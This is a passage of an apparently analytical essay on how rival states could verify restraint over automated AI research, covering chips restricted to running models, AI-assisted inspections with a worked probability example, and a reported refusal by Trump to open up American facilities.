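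The list would have to apply to places as well as uses. If supply software and advanced research share a building, a promise to leave the software alone is worthless. States could declare certain data centres for listed activities and keep research out of them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI chips could restrict themselves to certain kinds of work, such as running finished models but not training new ones. Chips locked in this way could still run thousands of AI systems doing research, which mostly need to read, reason and write code. Those systems could not train the next generation of models there, so inspectors would know to look for a second site.

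Someone would then have to check whether military facilities follow the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could one day do this by examining code on site and reporting only whether a facility complies, without revealing its secrets, though they call the idea speculative. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a given military data centre houses an automated research project, and that inspectors clear 95% of harmless centres and mistakenly clear 10% of dangerous ones. If the centre passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.6%, which should satisfy most rivals. If it fails, the chance rises only to about 49%. When dangerous sites are rare, even fairly good inspections will typically justify tolerance far more often than an attack, so a failed inspection should lead first to questions.

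Private companies would have to take part, because they run much of the most advanced research and the texts on military AI hardly bind them. The governments would also need to state what they offer in return. None of the official texts contains a promise not to commit sabotage, and a state that opened its data centres without one would mainly help its rival choose targets.

All of this would require far more openness than either government has offered. Trump ruled it out for the United States two days after he received Xi in Washington. According to CBS News, he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and put the American lead at a year or more. A leader who thinks he is that far ahead has little reason to let inspectors in, even though a rival who believes him has a strong reason to find out what they would see.
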